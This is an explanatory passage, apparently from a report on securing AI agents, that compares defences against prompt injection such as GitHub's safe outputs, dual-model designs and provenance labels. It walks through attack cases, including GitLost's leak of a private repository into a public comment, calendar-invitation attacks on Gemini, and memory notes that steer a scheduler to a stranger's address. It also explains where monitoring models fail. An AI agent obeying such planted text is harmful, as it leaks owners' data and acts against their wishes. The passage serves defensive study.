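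GitHub groups its protections into three layers. The substrate is the virtual machine, its kernel and the containers, including the three trusted ones. It should hold even if an attacker can run any code inside the agent's container, but a flaw in the kernel or the firewall could break it. The configuration layer determines which components start, how they connect and which tokens they receive, so it cannot help if the shop gives the agent a deploy key. The planning layer divides the run into stages and limits what each stage can pass to the next. It separates the agent's work from the writes, but it depends on the owner not permitting too much.

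The configuration layer can set hard limits, because GitHub's servers enforce the permissions on the agent's token and the agent cannot add to them.

### What strangers can still put in front of the agent

The gateway can filter GitHub content by author before it reaches the agent. In public repositories, it allows only content from owners, members and collaborators by default. A workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to turn this filter off to read them.

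GitHub also cleans the text of the issue or comment that starts a run. It disables mentions of other users, removes links to unapproved domains and cuts off very long text. This may stop some tricks that rely on formatting, but an instruction in plain English would still reach the agent.

Neither measure gives the web shop much protection. The author filter applies to GitHub content, and the support mail comes from elsewhere. The shop's runs start on a timer, so there is no text arriving with the trigger to clean. An instruction planted in an email would therefore probably reach the model unchanged, and the shop has to rely on the limits on what the agent can do next.

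### From a recorded request to a write

GitHub calls the permitted requests safe outputs. To request an issue, the agent calls a tool with a title and a body. A server in another container checks that the request has the right structure and adds it to a file. The tool then reports success, which means only that the server has recorded the request.

When the agent finishes, its job uploads the file to GitHub's artefact storage, and later jobs download it from there. The agent exits before anything changes on GitHub, so it cannot use the result of one write to plan another in the same run.

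GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets the order of the checks before a write:

1. The request has the required structure.
2. The number of requests of each type is within the owner's limit.
3. The software removes or neutralises dangerous content in the text.
4. It removes links to domains outside the allowed list.
5. The agent may write to the repository it has named.
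6. Any references to other issues or requests point to something that exists.

The job contacts GitHub to make the change only if the request passes every applicable check. If the requests exceed a limit, however, the specification requires the job to reject the whole batch. If a planted email led the nightly agent to request a second issue, the shop could lose its summary for that night. The job fails closed, but this also gives a stranger a way to suppress the report.

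The design avoids Hardy's confused deputy problem when the agent attaches a text file to an issue. A process without write permissions reads the file and stores its contents in the request. The job that can write to GitHub receives only those contents and never opens a path the agent supplied.

Code changes are harder to handle this way. The agent can write to the folder that holds the repository, and a process with a GitHub token later looks there for the code to push. According to the specification, an attacker could get the agent to create a misleading folder so that this process picks the wrong one. GitHub restricts where the process looks and checks the destination repository first. It acknowledges that the process could still push from the wrong folder, and recommends branch protection and review for the destination repository.

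### A second model checks the requests

A separate job can run what GitHub calls threat detection after the agent finishes and before the writing job starts. It starts a second agent, using the same AI engine as the workflow, with a security-focused prompt. This second agent, which cannot write to the repository, reads the recorded requests, the proposed code changes and the original prompt, and looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations.

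If the detection job finds a threat or fails to finish, the workflow stops before making any changes.

This check depends on a model's judgement, and the model reads text that an attacker may have influenced. A planted instruction could be written to mislead both agents, especially since they use the same engine. *Security Architecture* gives no error rates for the check, so it is hard to know how much protection it adds. The shop can add conventional scanners to the job, such as TruffleHog, which looks for leaked credentials. (The next section covers designs that divide a single run between two models.)

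Most of the other checks use fixed rules, and all of them have gaps.

| Check | What decides | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Author filter | Fixed rule | Text from outside GitHub, such as email |
| Firewall | Fixed rule | Data sent to a permitted domain |
| Structure, number and destination of requests | Fixed rule | A harmful request within the limits |
| Cleaning of text and links | Fixed rule | False or private information in plain words |
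| Removal of secrets | Fixed rule | Secrets in unfamiliar or disguised formats |
| Threat detection | A model | Anything the model misjudges |
| Approval, if the owner adds it | A person | Anything the reviewer overlooks |

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an administrator or maintainer can also override threat detection by replaying requests that it blocked in an earlier run. This is useful after a false alarm, but an engineer who finds a failed run in the morning might replay it without reading why it failed.

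### Four requests from an injected agent

Suppose a planted email leads the shop's nightly agent to try to open an issue, open a pull request, change a stored secret and publish a release.

The shop permits one issue, so this one goes through if threat detection finds nothing wrong. GitHub adds the "[nightly]" prefix and removes links to unapproved domains, but the body can still contain a false claim, such as that a supplier has new bank details. GitHub normally adds a footer that identifies the workflow and the run. The footer doesn't show which customer's email the claim came from, so an engineer could mistake the claim for the agent's own finding.

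The pull request can also go through, as a draft. If the agent changed a protected file, the setting in the example makes GitHub open an issue for review instead. The harmful code may be among the repository's proposed changes by morning, but it isn't in the main branch, and the shop's engineers can reject it.

GitHub has no safe output for changing a secret, so the request can't be passed on. The agent could try to make the change by contacting GitHub directly from its shell, but GitHub would reject the attempt because the agent's token is read-only. GitHub enforces this limit regardless of what either model does.

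Publishing a release fails for the same reason. The closest safe output edits the description of an existing release, and the shop hasn't enabled it. The agent also has no npm token for publishing a package.

The writing job has more power than the agent. To open a pull request, it needs permission to write to the repository's contents, which on GitHub also covers creating releases. The job doesn't create releases because its code has no operation for doing so. A bug in that code could therefore allow actions outside the short list of permitted requests, so the shop should keep its branch rules in place.

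### Permitted requests that start something else

The `dispatch-workflow` safe output lets an agent start other workflows that the owner has listed. In GitHub's example of such a workflow, the agent can choose "staging" or "production" as the deployment environment. If the shop added this output and listed its release workflow, it could accidentally let the nightly agent start a release, even though the agent never holds the deploy key.

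Labels can have a similar effect, because some teams set up workflows that start when somebody adds a particular label. GitHub lets owners block labels by pattern, and suggests this for repositories with too many safe labels to list. Comments can also start other bots. By default, GitHub leaves the first ten bot mentions in an agent's output active and disables the rest, but an owner can set this limit to zero.

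Some configurations also merge code without a person. An experimental safe output merges a pull request once it passes the repository's policy checks, and an owner can set new pull requests to merge automatically. GitHub withholds the automatic merge if threat detection returns a warning. An agent allowed to submit reviews can also approve a pull request unless the owner limits it to comments, which GitHub recommends. If the shop's release system builds from the main branch, any of these settings could help a stranger's change reach customers.

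By default, an agent can comment only on the issue that started the run. No issue starts a scheduled run, so the owner has to either name one or let the agent choose any. Naming one is safer, and it is enough for a nightly report.

### GitLost: a private repository in a public comment

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that on 7 July Noma Security disclosed the best-known attack on this system, which the company named GitLost.

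According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. When Noma hid instructions in a public issue, the agent read a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

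The agent didn't need write permission for this. It requested a comment, which the owner had allowed, and the separate job posted it. Moving the write to another job protected the credential, but the workflow still had all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: it read a stranger's text, had access to private data and could communicate externally.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presented GitLost as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the configuration. The configuration clearly mattered, since GitHub explains that a workflow can read other repositories only if the owner supplies a personal access token that covers them. But GitHub's software accepted a combination of settings that let private data flow into a public comment,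 and an owner could easily have had a good reason for choosing each one.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that Noma considered the flaw impossible to fix in code and that GitHub had not yet documented it. Noma's claim is reasonable if it means no patch can guarantee that a model never follows planted text. But code can stop the leak by blocking public posts after a run has read private data.

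GitHub's specification of 1 October lists private-to-public exposure as a threat and describes a restriction of this kind, which by default prevents private workflows from sending data to public destinations. In strict mode, the compiler rejects attempts to turn the restriction off. The restriction may not be a response to Noma's report, because the entry on this threat doesn't mention GitLost and GitHub had announced in March that it planned controls based on a repository's visibility and an author's role.

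It is also unclear whether the restriction would have stopped GitLost. The specification applies it to "private workflows", but Noma's attack began with an issue in a public repository. The default author filter for public repositories might have hidden a stranger's issue from the agent, but a workflow that answers the public would need to turn that filter off. The most reliable precaution is to withhold the token for private repositories from any workflow that can post in public.

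The web shop's simplest protection is to keep the nightly issue in a private repository. The summary may quote customers and mention their orders, so posting it in a public repository could expose private data even without an attack.

### Notes and caches that pass between runs

Agentic workflows can store notes for later runs, so a stranger's claim could carry over from one run to the next, as happened with OpenClaw's memory. GitHub's specification addresses this by giving each run one of four trust levels. Each level has its own cache and its own branch of the stored notes. A run can read notes from more trusted runs but not from less trusted ones. If the software enforces this correctly, a run that reads unfiltered public issues cannot leave a false note for one that reads only approved content.

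However, the specification bases a run's trust level on its filter settings for GitHub content. The nightly agent could receive a high level because it reads GitHub content only from trusted authors, even though it also reads email from strangers. The shop should turn off stored notes for that workflow or set its trust level to the lowest.

Owners still have to separate ordinary build caches themselves, and GitHub advises against sharing writable ones between trusted and untrusted runs.

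### Custom jobs, cloud tokens and edits to the workflow

An owner can add a custom job that receives the agent's requests and carries out actions GitHub doesn't provide, such as a deployment. Custom jobs don't inherit all the protections of the built-in outputs. If the shop wrote one that held the deploy key and released whatever version the agent named, the planted email could still cause a release. A safer job would accept only versions an engineer had already approved.

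Owners can also give the agent direct write permissions outside strict mode, which would let its writes bypass the limits on safe outputs. GitHub describes both custom jobs and direct permissions as separate trust boundaries, so owners have to assess them separately.

The `id-token: write` permission deserves particular care because it looks harmless. According to GitHub, it doesn't allow changes to a repository and doesn't require a safe output. It lets the workflow identify itself to an outside service through OIDC, as npm's trusted publishing does. GitHub's example uses it to deploy to Amazon's cloud. The compiler only displays a reminder for the owner to check which identities the cloud provider accepts. If the shop's provider accepted the nightly workflow, the agent might be able to deploy without going through the checks described above.

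All these limits depend on who can change the workflow. The compiler stores a fingerprint of the settings so that the run can detect later tampering. This doesn't stop someone with access to the repository from changing the settings and recompiling, so GitHub recommends branch protection and code review.

The prompt is easier to change because GitHub loads it when the run starts, so an edit takes effect on the next run without recompiling. An edit to the prompt cannot give the agent new permissions, but it can redirect the agent to anything the current settings allow. The shop should require review for the Markdown file as well as the lock file.

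### Holding the requests until morning

The shop can test a new workflow in staged mode, which shows what each request would do without carrying it out. Once the workflow is live, the shop can require a person's approval before any writes. In GitHub's example, an approval job starts after threat detection and waits for a designated reviewer. The writing job cannot begin until the approval job finishes. GitHub's servers enforce the wait, so a prompt-injected agent cannot skip it.

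As with npm's staged publishing, the reviewer can inspect the finished requests before approving them. But one approval lets the whole writing job run, so a reviewer who wants the nightly summary might approve the job without looking closely at the pull request that comes with it. The shop could put the summary and the code fixes in separate workflows and require approval only for the fixes. The summary would then be ready when the staff arrived, while the proposed code waited for an engineer.

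## Separation inside one run: two models, restricted data and the measured cost

A release can wait until an engineer asks for it, but the decision to pay a refund depends on the customer's email. If the web shop wants refunds to go out overnight, one run has to read a stranger's email and pay money based on it. A separate writing job like the one in GitHub Agentic Workflows would keep the payment key away from the agent, but it would still pay whatever the agent requested within the job's limits.

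Researchers have therefore tried splitting the run itself into a part that reads the email but cannot act and a part that acts without ever reading the email. They have also measured how much work such agents still finish and how often they must stop to ask a person.

### A refund handled by two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an agent made of two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model takes instructions from the owner and can request tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The program, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools, keeps their results in variables, and gives the privileged model only the names of those variables.

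Suppose the shop refunds small orders without asking why. A run could go like this:

1. The controller gives the owner's standing instruction to the privileged model, which asks for the next email in the refund mailbox.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as `$EMAIL`, and tells the privileged model only that the variable exists.
3. The privileged model asks for the order number and the amount in `$EMAIL`. The controller sends the question and the text to the quarantined model, then stores the answers as `$ORDER` and `$AMOUNT`.
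4. The privileged model requests a refund of `$AMOUNT` on `$ORDER`.
5. The controller fills in the real values and calls the payment service.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the customer records, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it has no tool to do so. The privileged model never reads the instruction. The email therefore can't add an action to the run.

An email can still change the values that the quarantined model returns. A customer who paid £40 could write an email that leads the model to return £400 or someone else's order number. The controller would fill in the wrong value and pay.

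The shop can prevent most of this with ordinary code. The payment program can take the amount from the shop's order records, send the money only to the card used for the purchase, and require the customer to log in and confirm that the order is theirs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar login check for a furniture shop's chatbot that files returns. With these checks, a planted instruction gets the customer little more than an honest request would.

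The split between the models is a configuration boundary because the controller enforces it. If the payment provider also rejects refunds larger than the original payment, that limit is a hard boundary.

### Private data in the reply

The quarantined model might also draft the reply to the customer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, shows how an injection can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan was always going to send, without adding a tool call. This could happen at the web shop if the model were given the staff's notes on customers when drafting the reply.

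Information-flow control labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, then checks the labels before the data goes anywhere sensitive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that splitting the models stops an attacker from choosing the actions, while the labels stop the attacker's data from reaching sensitive places. Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines the two. According to Willison, it turns the owner's command into a short program and checks what goes into and comes out of each step.

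The labels have to follow decisions as well as data. If a program branches on private data, an observer may learn something about that data from the branch it took. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this leak, although *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* does not model it.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

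### Six ways to limit an agent that reads untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the dual-model design as one of six patterns that follow the same rule: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The patterns give up generality to achieve this, so each suits a particular kind of task and none is meant for a general-purpose agent.

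| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data | The values in those actions, such as the body of an email |
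| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the document that contains the text |
| Dual model | One model plans and another reads | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the data | The values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the request from the context before the model writes its reply | The action taken on the request |

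The shop could combine map-reduce with the dual-model design by starting a new quarantined model for each email. Otherwise, one customer's email could affect the order number that the model reads from the next email.

### Returning a number or a choice from a list

The shop's real refund policy probably depends on the reason. A customer with a broken mug should get a refund immediately, while one who has changed their mind should send the mug back first. The privileged model can't tell these cases apart when it sees only `$EMAIL`.

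Willison allowed one exception. The quarantined model may sort text into a fixed set of categories, and the controller may pass the category on after checking that it belongs to the set. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model can send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance, so it can't send free text.

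For a refund, it might return the order number, a reason chosen from "damaged", "wrong item", "late", "changed mind" and "other", and a true-or-false value for whether the customer has sent the item back. The privileged model can then pay the refund, ask for the item or leave the case for staff. None of these values can hold an instruction. The method also limits the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

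The same idea would suit part of the shop's nightly log check. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of planted text in security logs, includes a defence that limits the assistant's answer to a fixed form, such as a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. An attacker who controls a log entry might still cause a wrong verdict, but could not put their own message into the report.

Restricted types don't work when the wording itself matters. A complaint that fits no category becomes "other" and waits for a person, and a summary of recurring complaints isn't much use if it leaves out what customers wrote. Restricted types also don't protect against lies. A customer can falsely claim that the mug was broken, and the shop loses the money just as it would through prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues treat misleading input like this as a separate problem, which is a reasonable way to define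 their study.

### What restricted types cost in completed tasks

Jacob and colleagues built three agents in which the model that acts must consider untrusted text, so a strict dual-model design would not have worked. They compared each agent with an ordinary, unprotected version.

| Task | Model | Completed: unprotected | Completed: protected | Attacks succeeding: unprotected | Attacks succeeding: protected |
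|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent handled 500 requests on WebShop, a simulated online store. The quarantined model gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model received only the median scores and the number of reviews. With medians, one dishonest review also has little effect when there are many others.

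To test meeting scheduling, the researchers simulated 100 pairs of people exchanging emails. The quarantined model reduced each exchange to a list of time slots, which is nearly all that scheduling requires, so protecting the agent did not reduce its performance.

Bug fixing was much harder. The researchers used 180 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems in public code. The quarantined model returned the type of bug, the files and line numbers involved, and the likely size of the fix. A planner that had not seen the report then proposed three fixes, and a judge that had seen the report returned only the number of the best one. The success rate still fell by about a third, because people explain bugs in sentences and the fixing agent could not read them. The researchers also had to test extensively to decide what the quarantined model should return.

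The zeros in the last column cover only attacks that used fixed text, which the researchers wrote in advance and did not adapt to the protected agents. In the bug-fixing test, an attack succeeded only if the agent created a particular extra file. An attacker who understood the design would more likely try to send the agent to the wrong lines of code, which the test would not have counted as a success. The design gives good reason to believe that injected commands can't get through, but the experiment shows little about how much damage misleading values could do.

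Some of the same researchers have since tried a looser approach in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that restricted types often reduce performance too much and need a new design for each task. Its reading agent instead sends the acting agent free-text hints with a strict length limit. The paper reports that this design achieved high task completion on software and tool-use benchmarks and prevented the attacks tested. Its security depends on the assumption that short injections rarely defeat the strongest current models. This seems risky for refunds, since "the customer is owed a full refund" is short and looks like an ordinary hint.

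### How many approvals a labelled agent needs

Nobody is available to approve actions during a scheduled run, so the share of tasks an agent can finish without approval matters more to the web shop than the share it can finish with help. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, mostly Microsoft researchers, measured both in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to strict defences. Those studies compared a protected agent, which could act only when its policy allowed, with an unprotected agent that could do anything. In practice, many products make an unprotected agent stop and ask before each consequential action. Counting those stops changes the comparison considerably.

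The experiment used fixed policies that ordinary software enforces. Under the main policy, an agent can take a consequential action without approval only if it decided on the action in a trusted context. Reading an untrusted email makes the context untrusted, and anything the agent produces from that context is also labeled untrusted. Another policy lets the agent send data only to people who may already read it. When an action would break a policy, the software asks a person to approve it.

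The researchers compared four designs. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action. The second adds labels and asks only when a policy requires it. FIDES, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, also hides untrusted text in variables, as Willison proposed. Its planner can open a variable, but limits then apply. Their new agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about the policies so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily.

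Prudentia can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten errands, the person endorses the email once and the agent carries out all ten. This saves time, but if the person overlooks a planted instruction in the email, endorsing the email approves that instruction too.

They tested the designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. These were the results with GPT-5, the most capable of the four models on this benchmark:

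| Design | Tasks completed, any number of approvals | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

The approval counts are averages over repeated runs and cover only the tasks the agent completed. The last column matters most for an overnight job. With no one present, Prudentia finished about twice as many tasks as the basic agent, and with GPT-5 the protection did not reduce the overall completion rate.

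The older GPT-4o did much worse. The basic agent completed 72.2 per cent of tasks with unlimited approvals, compared with 61.4 per cent for Prudentia and 56.3 per cent for FIDES. Prudentia also needed more approvals than FIDES. A design in which the model plans around policies evidently needs a model that plans well. The other two models, o3-mini and o4-mini, gave results closer to GPT-5's.

Prudentia also used more text. With GPT-4o, it cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels, but still only four to six US cents. The researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

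Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo without attacks, assuming that the policies would block any harmful action or that a person would reject it. They did test attacks using WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Between 15 and 61 per cent of attacks diverted the basic agent, depending on the model and site, and none diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But these were the benchmark's own fixed attacks, and the tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, neither of which requires reading the post.

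A refund is less convenient because the decision to pay depends on what the customer wrote. If the agent has to read the email itself, the main policy will block the payment until a person approves it. The shop could let the run pay without approval by treating a restricted value, such as "damaged", as a sufficient reason, but it would have to accept that some customers will lie.

Kolluri and colleagues point out that a policy check can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not as a way to catch mistakes by a model that has misunderstood the task.

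### Separate roles for proposing, reviewing and executing

Another way to divide a run is to assume the agent may propose anything and control what happens to the proposal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested such a system on a single Windows machine. A planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against 17 written rules, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the record.

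The gate is ordinary code, so it avoids a weakness in systems where one AI agent reviews another. Jing cites a warning from the security company Kovrr that agents can route approvals through one another, whereas a person can't approve their own request.

The benchmark has 313 cases, including normal operations, openly dangerous ones, and attempts to disguise a dangerous command. It starts from an action the agent has already proposed, so it doesn't measure how often an injection misleads the model. Jing compared eight versions of the system, adding protections over the series.

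| Version | Disguised attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% |
| Rules that check the text of a command | 43.6% |
| All the separate roles | 30.8% |
| All the separate roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox caused all of the last drop, because it limits file changes however the agent writes the command. Separating the roles still left nearly a third of the attacks working because the gate's rules, like Claude Code's deny rules, miss some reworded commands.

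The final version refused 6 of 54 normal operations, or 11.1 per cent. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed changes in fewer places. At the shop, a job would pass review and then fail, which is annoying but fairly easy to fix by matching the two sets of permissions.

Jing also gave three current models a prompt that required approval for dangerous actions and asked them to judge 150 of the cases. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, because an agent working alone might approve itself. A nightly run that treated an unanswered request as a refusal would have stopped some of these attacks. The 7.7 per cent figure follows the same counting rule, but the models judged a smaller sample, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

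The study has other limits. Jing wrote the attacks before testing and did not adapt them to the system's responses. The 7.7 per cent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 had an effect, almost the same rate, but they were not the five that the simulation had predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive, where the sandbox did not restrict deletion. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

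Rules for refunds could be much simpler than rules for Windows commands. The gate would check that the order exists, that the customer has paid for it, and that the shop has not already refunded it. An attacker has far fewer ways to disguise a bad payment request because it has a few fixed fields.

### When to take the action out of the run

To divide a run, someone has to decide which values the reading model may return, write the policies, and maintain them as the job changes. The agent may also complete fewer tasks. Moving the privileged action out of the run avoids most of this, and it adds very little work when a person was going to look at the result anyway.

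In bug fixing, for example, the unprotected agent fixed 68 per cent of the bugs and the protected one 45 per cent. If an engineer reviews every fix before it goes into the main code, the shop may do better to let the unprotected agent read the whole report on a machine with no credentials and propose a change. The reviewer then becomes the main defence, which is a hard job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a misled coding agent could add a reference to a malicious package, which a developer might then install. But the engineer has to review the protected agent's code too, since restricted types don't make its fixes correct.

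Releases are an even clearer case. An engineer already starts them, so the shop doesn't need to build a two-model system to let the nightly run deploy safely.

Refunds, by contrast, are less suited to staff approval because they are numerous, small and repetitive. If 60 requests arrive overnight and each takes two minutes to check, staff spend two hours every morning on work the agent was supposed to do. They would also probably start approving requests without reading them. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Kolluri and colleagues cite approval fatigue as a reason to reduce the number of approval requests.

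The shop could let the run pay refunds of up to £50 per order, with a limit of £600 a night, when the order records and the restricted reason support them, and leave the rest for staff to check in the morning. If the payment program enforces both limits, a fault or an attack can't cost more than £600 before someone sees the report. Staff would have far fewer cases to check, and these would be the ones where a mistake costs most.

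Anyone checking a case needs to see the customer's email and the order record side by side. The quarantined model's summary isn't enough, because the person asking for the money may have influenced it.

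## Planted content that waits for the owner's own request

Designers often protect a privileged action by reserving it for the owner. Claude Code has commands that only a person can start, and OpenClaw has tools that work only when the owner asks. These rules stop a stranger's text from starting the action while the agent is reading that text. But the text can stay in the agent's conversation or memory until the owner next asks for something. The owner then starts the action, so a check on who started it passes.

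### A calendar invitation that took effect later

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used only their own accounts to demonstrate this on Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The attacker knows the victim's email address and sends an email or a calendar invitation with instructions in the title. When the victim asks about upcoming events, Gemini brings the title into the conversation along with the genuine appointments.

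In Gemini, a main model, the orchestrator, planned the work and called smaller agents for the calendar, the mailbox or the user's smart-home devices. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, so text that the calendar agent had read could not start the smart-home agent directly. But the calendar agent returned its output, including the planted title, to the orchestrator. The title took effect on a later turn, when the user replied with something ordinary, such as thanks.

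The study groups 14 scenarios into five classes, according to whether the planted text corrupts one conversation, corrupts long-term memory, misuses the tools of the agent that read it, starts a different agent, or starts another app on the phone. In the demonstrations, Gemini deleted calendar events, opened windows in a flat, started a Zoom video call and sent email subject lines to an outside server. Some scenarios rest on less evidence. The researchers took the memory case from an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger, and presented phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out.

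They rated 73 per cent of the threats as a high to critical risk, using a scale adapted from a car-security standard. (In their list of ratings, ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71 per cent, fall in that range.) The rating combines the possible harm with how easily someone could mount the attack. The study doesn't report how often each attack worked.

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google responded by requiring the user's confirmation for more kinds of sensitive action, handling suspicious links more strictly, and improving its classifiers for detecting planted instructions. It reported that the defences worked in internal tests that reran the original scenarios with many variations, but it published no success rates with its reply.

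Confirmation is the most relevant of these changes because it applies just before the action, even if the user started the turn. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) of Google's AI security team writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish still lists confirmation among Google's rule-based defences, along with limits on which tools the assistant may use in sequence.

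### Text that outlasts the conversation

Most of the Gemini attacks needed the victim to continue the same conversation. An agent with long-term memory can keep planted text for much longer. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models over several sessions and found that planted text in memory files could change what the agents did later. The success rate varied widely between models. Even a model that refused a malicious instruction might leave it in memory, where it could take effect in a later session or with a weaker model.

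*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) calls this kind of attack a sleeper channel. An attacker's text enters the agent through one route, and the agent stores it. The text takes effect later, often through a different route, without the attacker doing anything more.

They classify these attacks by where the text is kept and how far the effect is from the original reading. The text can remain in the conversation, long-term memory, a skill the agent wrote, a file or a scheduled job. The effect can come in the same conversation, in a later session, through another messaging channel, in a message to the owner's contacts, or in a program outside the agent. That makes 25 combinations. Earlier research had covered two, five are impossible by definition, and the paper leaves 14 aside. It describes the other four:

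| Where the text waits | How it takes effect | OpenClaw settings required |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | A note from an email influences a message the agent sends | The paper's baseline profile |
| A skill | A skill written in a group chat runs in the owner's main session | Write access to the shared workspace, which is off by default |
| A file | A changed startup file runs when the owner opens a terminal | A more permissive profile |
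| A scheduled job | The scheduler sends data to a stranger's address | A more permissive profile, with scheduling and outside network access |

Maloyan and Namiot worked through only the scheduled job in detail, using OpenClaw's code as of 27 April 2026. Their other three cases are sketches that depend partly on behaviour they had not confirmed.

### A daily check with a stranger's address

Suppose a stranger emails the web shop a helpful-looking tip about running a daily health check on its website and sending the results to a web address given in the email. A background run reads the mailbox and saves a short note about the tip, including the address, without using any privileged tool.

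A few days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the daily check from that email. The agent finds the note and requests a scheduled job that sends its results to the address. Only the owner may use the scheduler, but the owner made this request, so the scheduler accepts the job and the shop's daily report goes to a stranger.

The request passed the check for whether it came from the owner, but nothing checked who had chosen the destination. According to Maloyan and Namiot, OpenClaw's scheduler accepted any ordinary web address, and the owner could see that the agent was using the scheduler but not that the address came from a stranger's email.

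This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The stranger supplies an address, and the agent uses the owner's authority to send data there.

Fixing OpenClaw's owner downgrade would not prevent this. The downgrade lowers the authority of the run that reads the email, but saving a note requires no special authority. OpenClaw can require approval for shell commands, but scheduling a job isn't a shell command. Those approvals also depend only on the command, not on where its contents came from.

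OpenClaw puts markers around outside text and adds a warning for the model. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model this warning, the marked note and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid job with the stranger's address, and in the other it returned an empty request. A two-stage version produced the attacker's result in 7 of 10 trials.

This was a small test of one unnamed model, with no comparison group without the warning. The owner had also asked for the check described in the email, so a model trying only to follow the owner's request would probably have used the same address. Still, the warning was not enough to stop the model from using it.

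### Labels that follow the text

Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate outside the model that checks where the information behind an action came from. Each incoming item gets a source label that records its channel, sender and device. The owner decides which combinations of sender and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel would be too broad, since both colleagues and strangers can send email.

For an item $b$, $\tau(b)$ is the set of labels it received on arrival, and $\Pi(b)$ is the set of all labels that contributed to it. For a new item, the two sets are the same. When the agent makes something from items $b_1$ to $b_n$, such as a summary, the result inherits all their labels:

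$$\Pi(f(b_1,\ldots,b_n)) = \bigcup_i \bigl(\tau(b_i) \cup \Pi(b_i)\bigr)$$

A summary of a trusted message and an untrusted one therefore has both labels. Neither rewording the text nor adding trusted material can remove a label.

The gate applies the same rule to a consequential action $\alpha$, such as sending a message, changing the schedule or running most shell commands. The action inherits the labels of everything in its causal context:

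$$\Pi_\alpha = \bigcup_{x \in causal(\alpha)} \bigl(\tau(x) \cup \Pi(x)\bigr)$$

The causal context includes the standing instructions, earlier turns, tool results, loaded skills and retrieved notes. It also includes the text of the model's own tool request, so that the stranger's label still applies when the model paraphrases the note.

For the web shop, let $S$ be the label for the stranger's email and $O$ the label for a direct message from the owner's phone. The owner trusts only $O$. Leaving out the standing instructions, which would only add another $O$, the labels are:

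| Item | Label on arrival, $\tau$ | All contributing labels, $\Pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email | $\{S\}$ | $\{S\}$ |
| The note saved by the background run | None | $\{S\}$ |
| The owner's request | $\{O\}$ | $\{O\}$ |
| The model's request to the scheduler | None | $\{S, O\}$ |

The email itself is no longer in the conversation, but the note is. The action's labels are therefore

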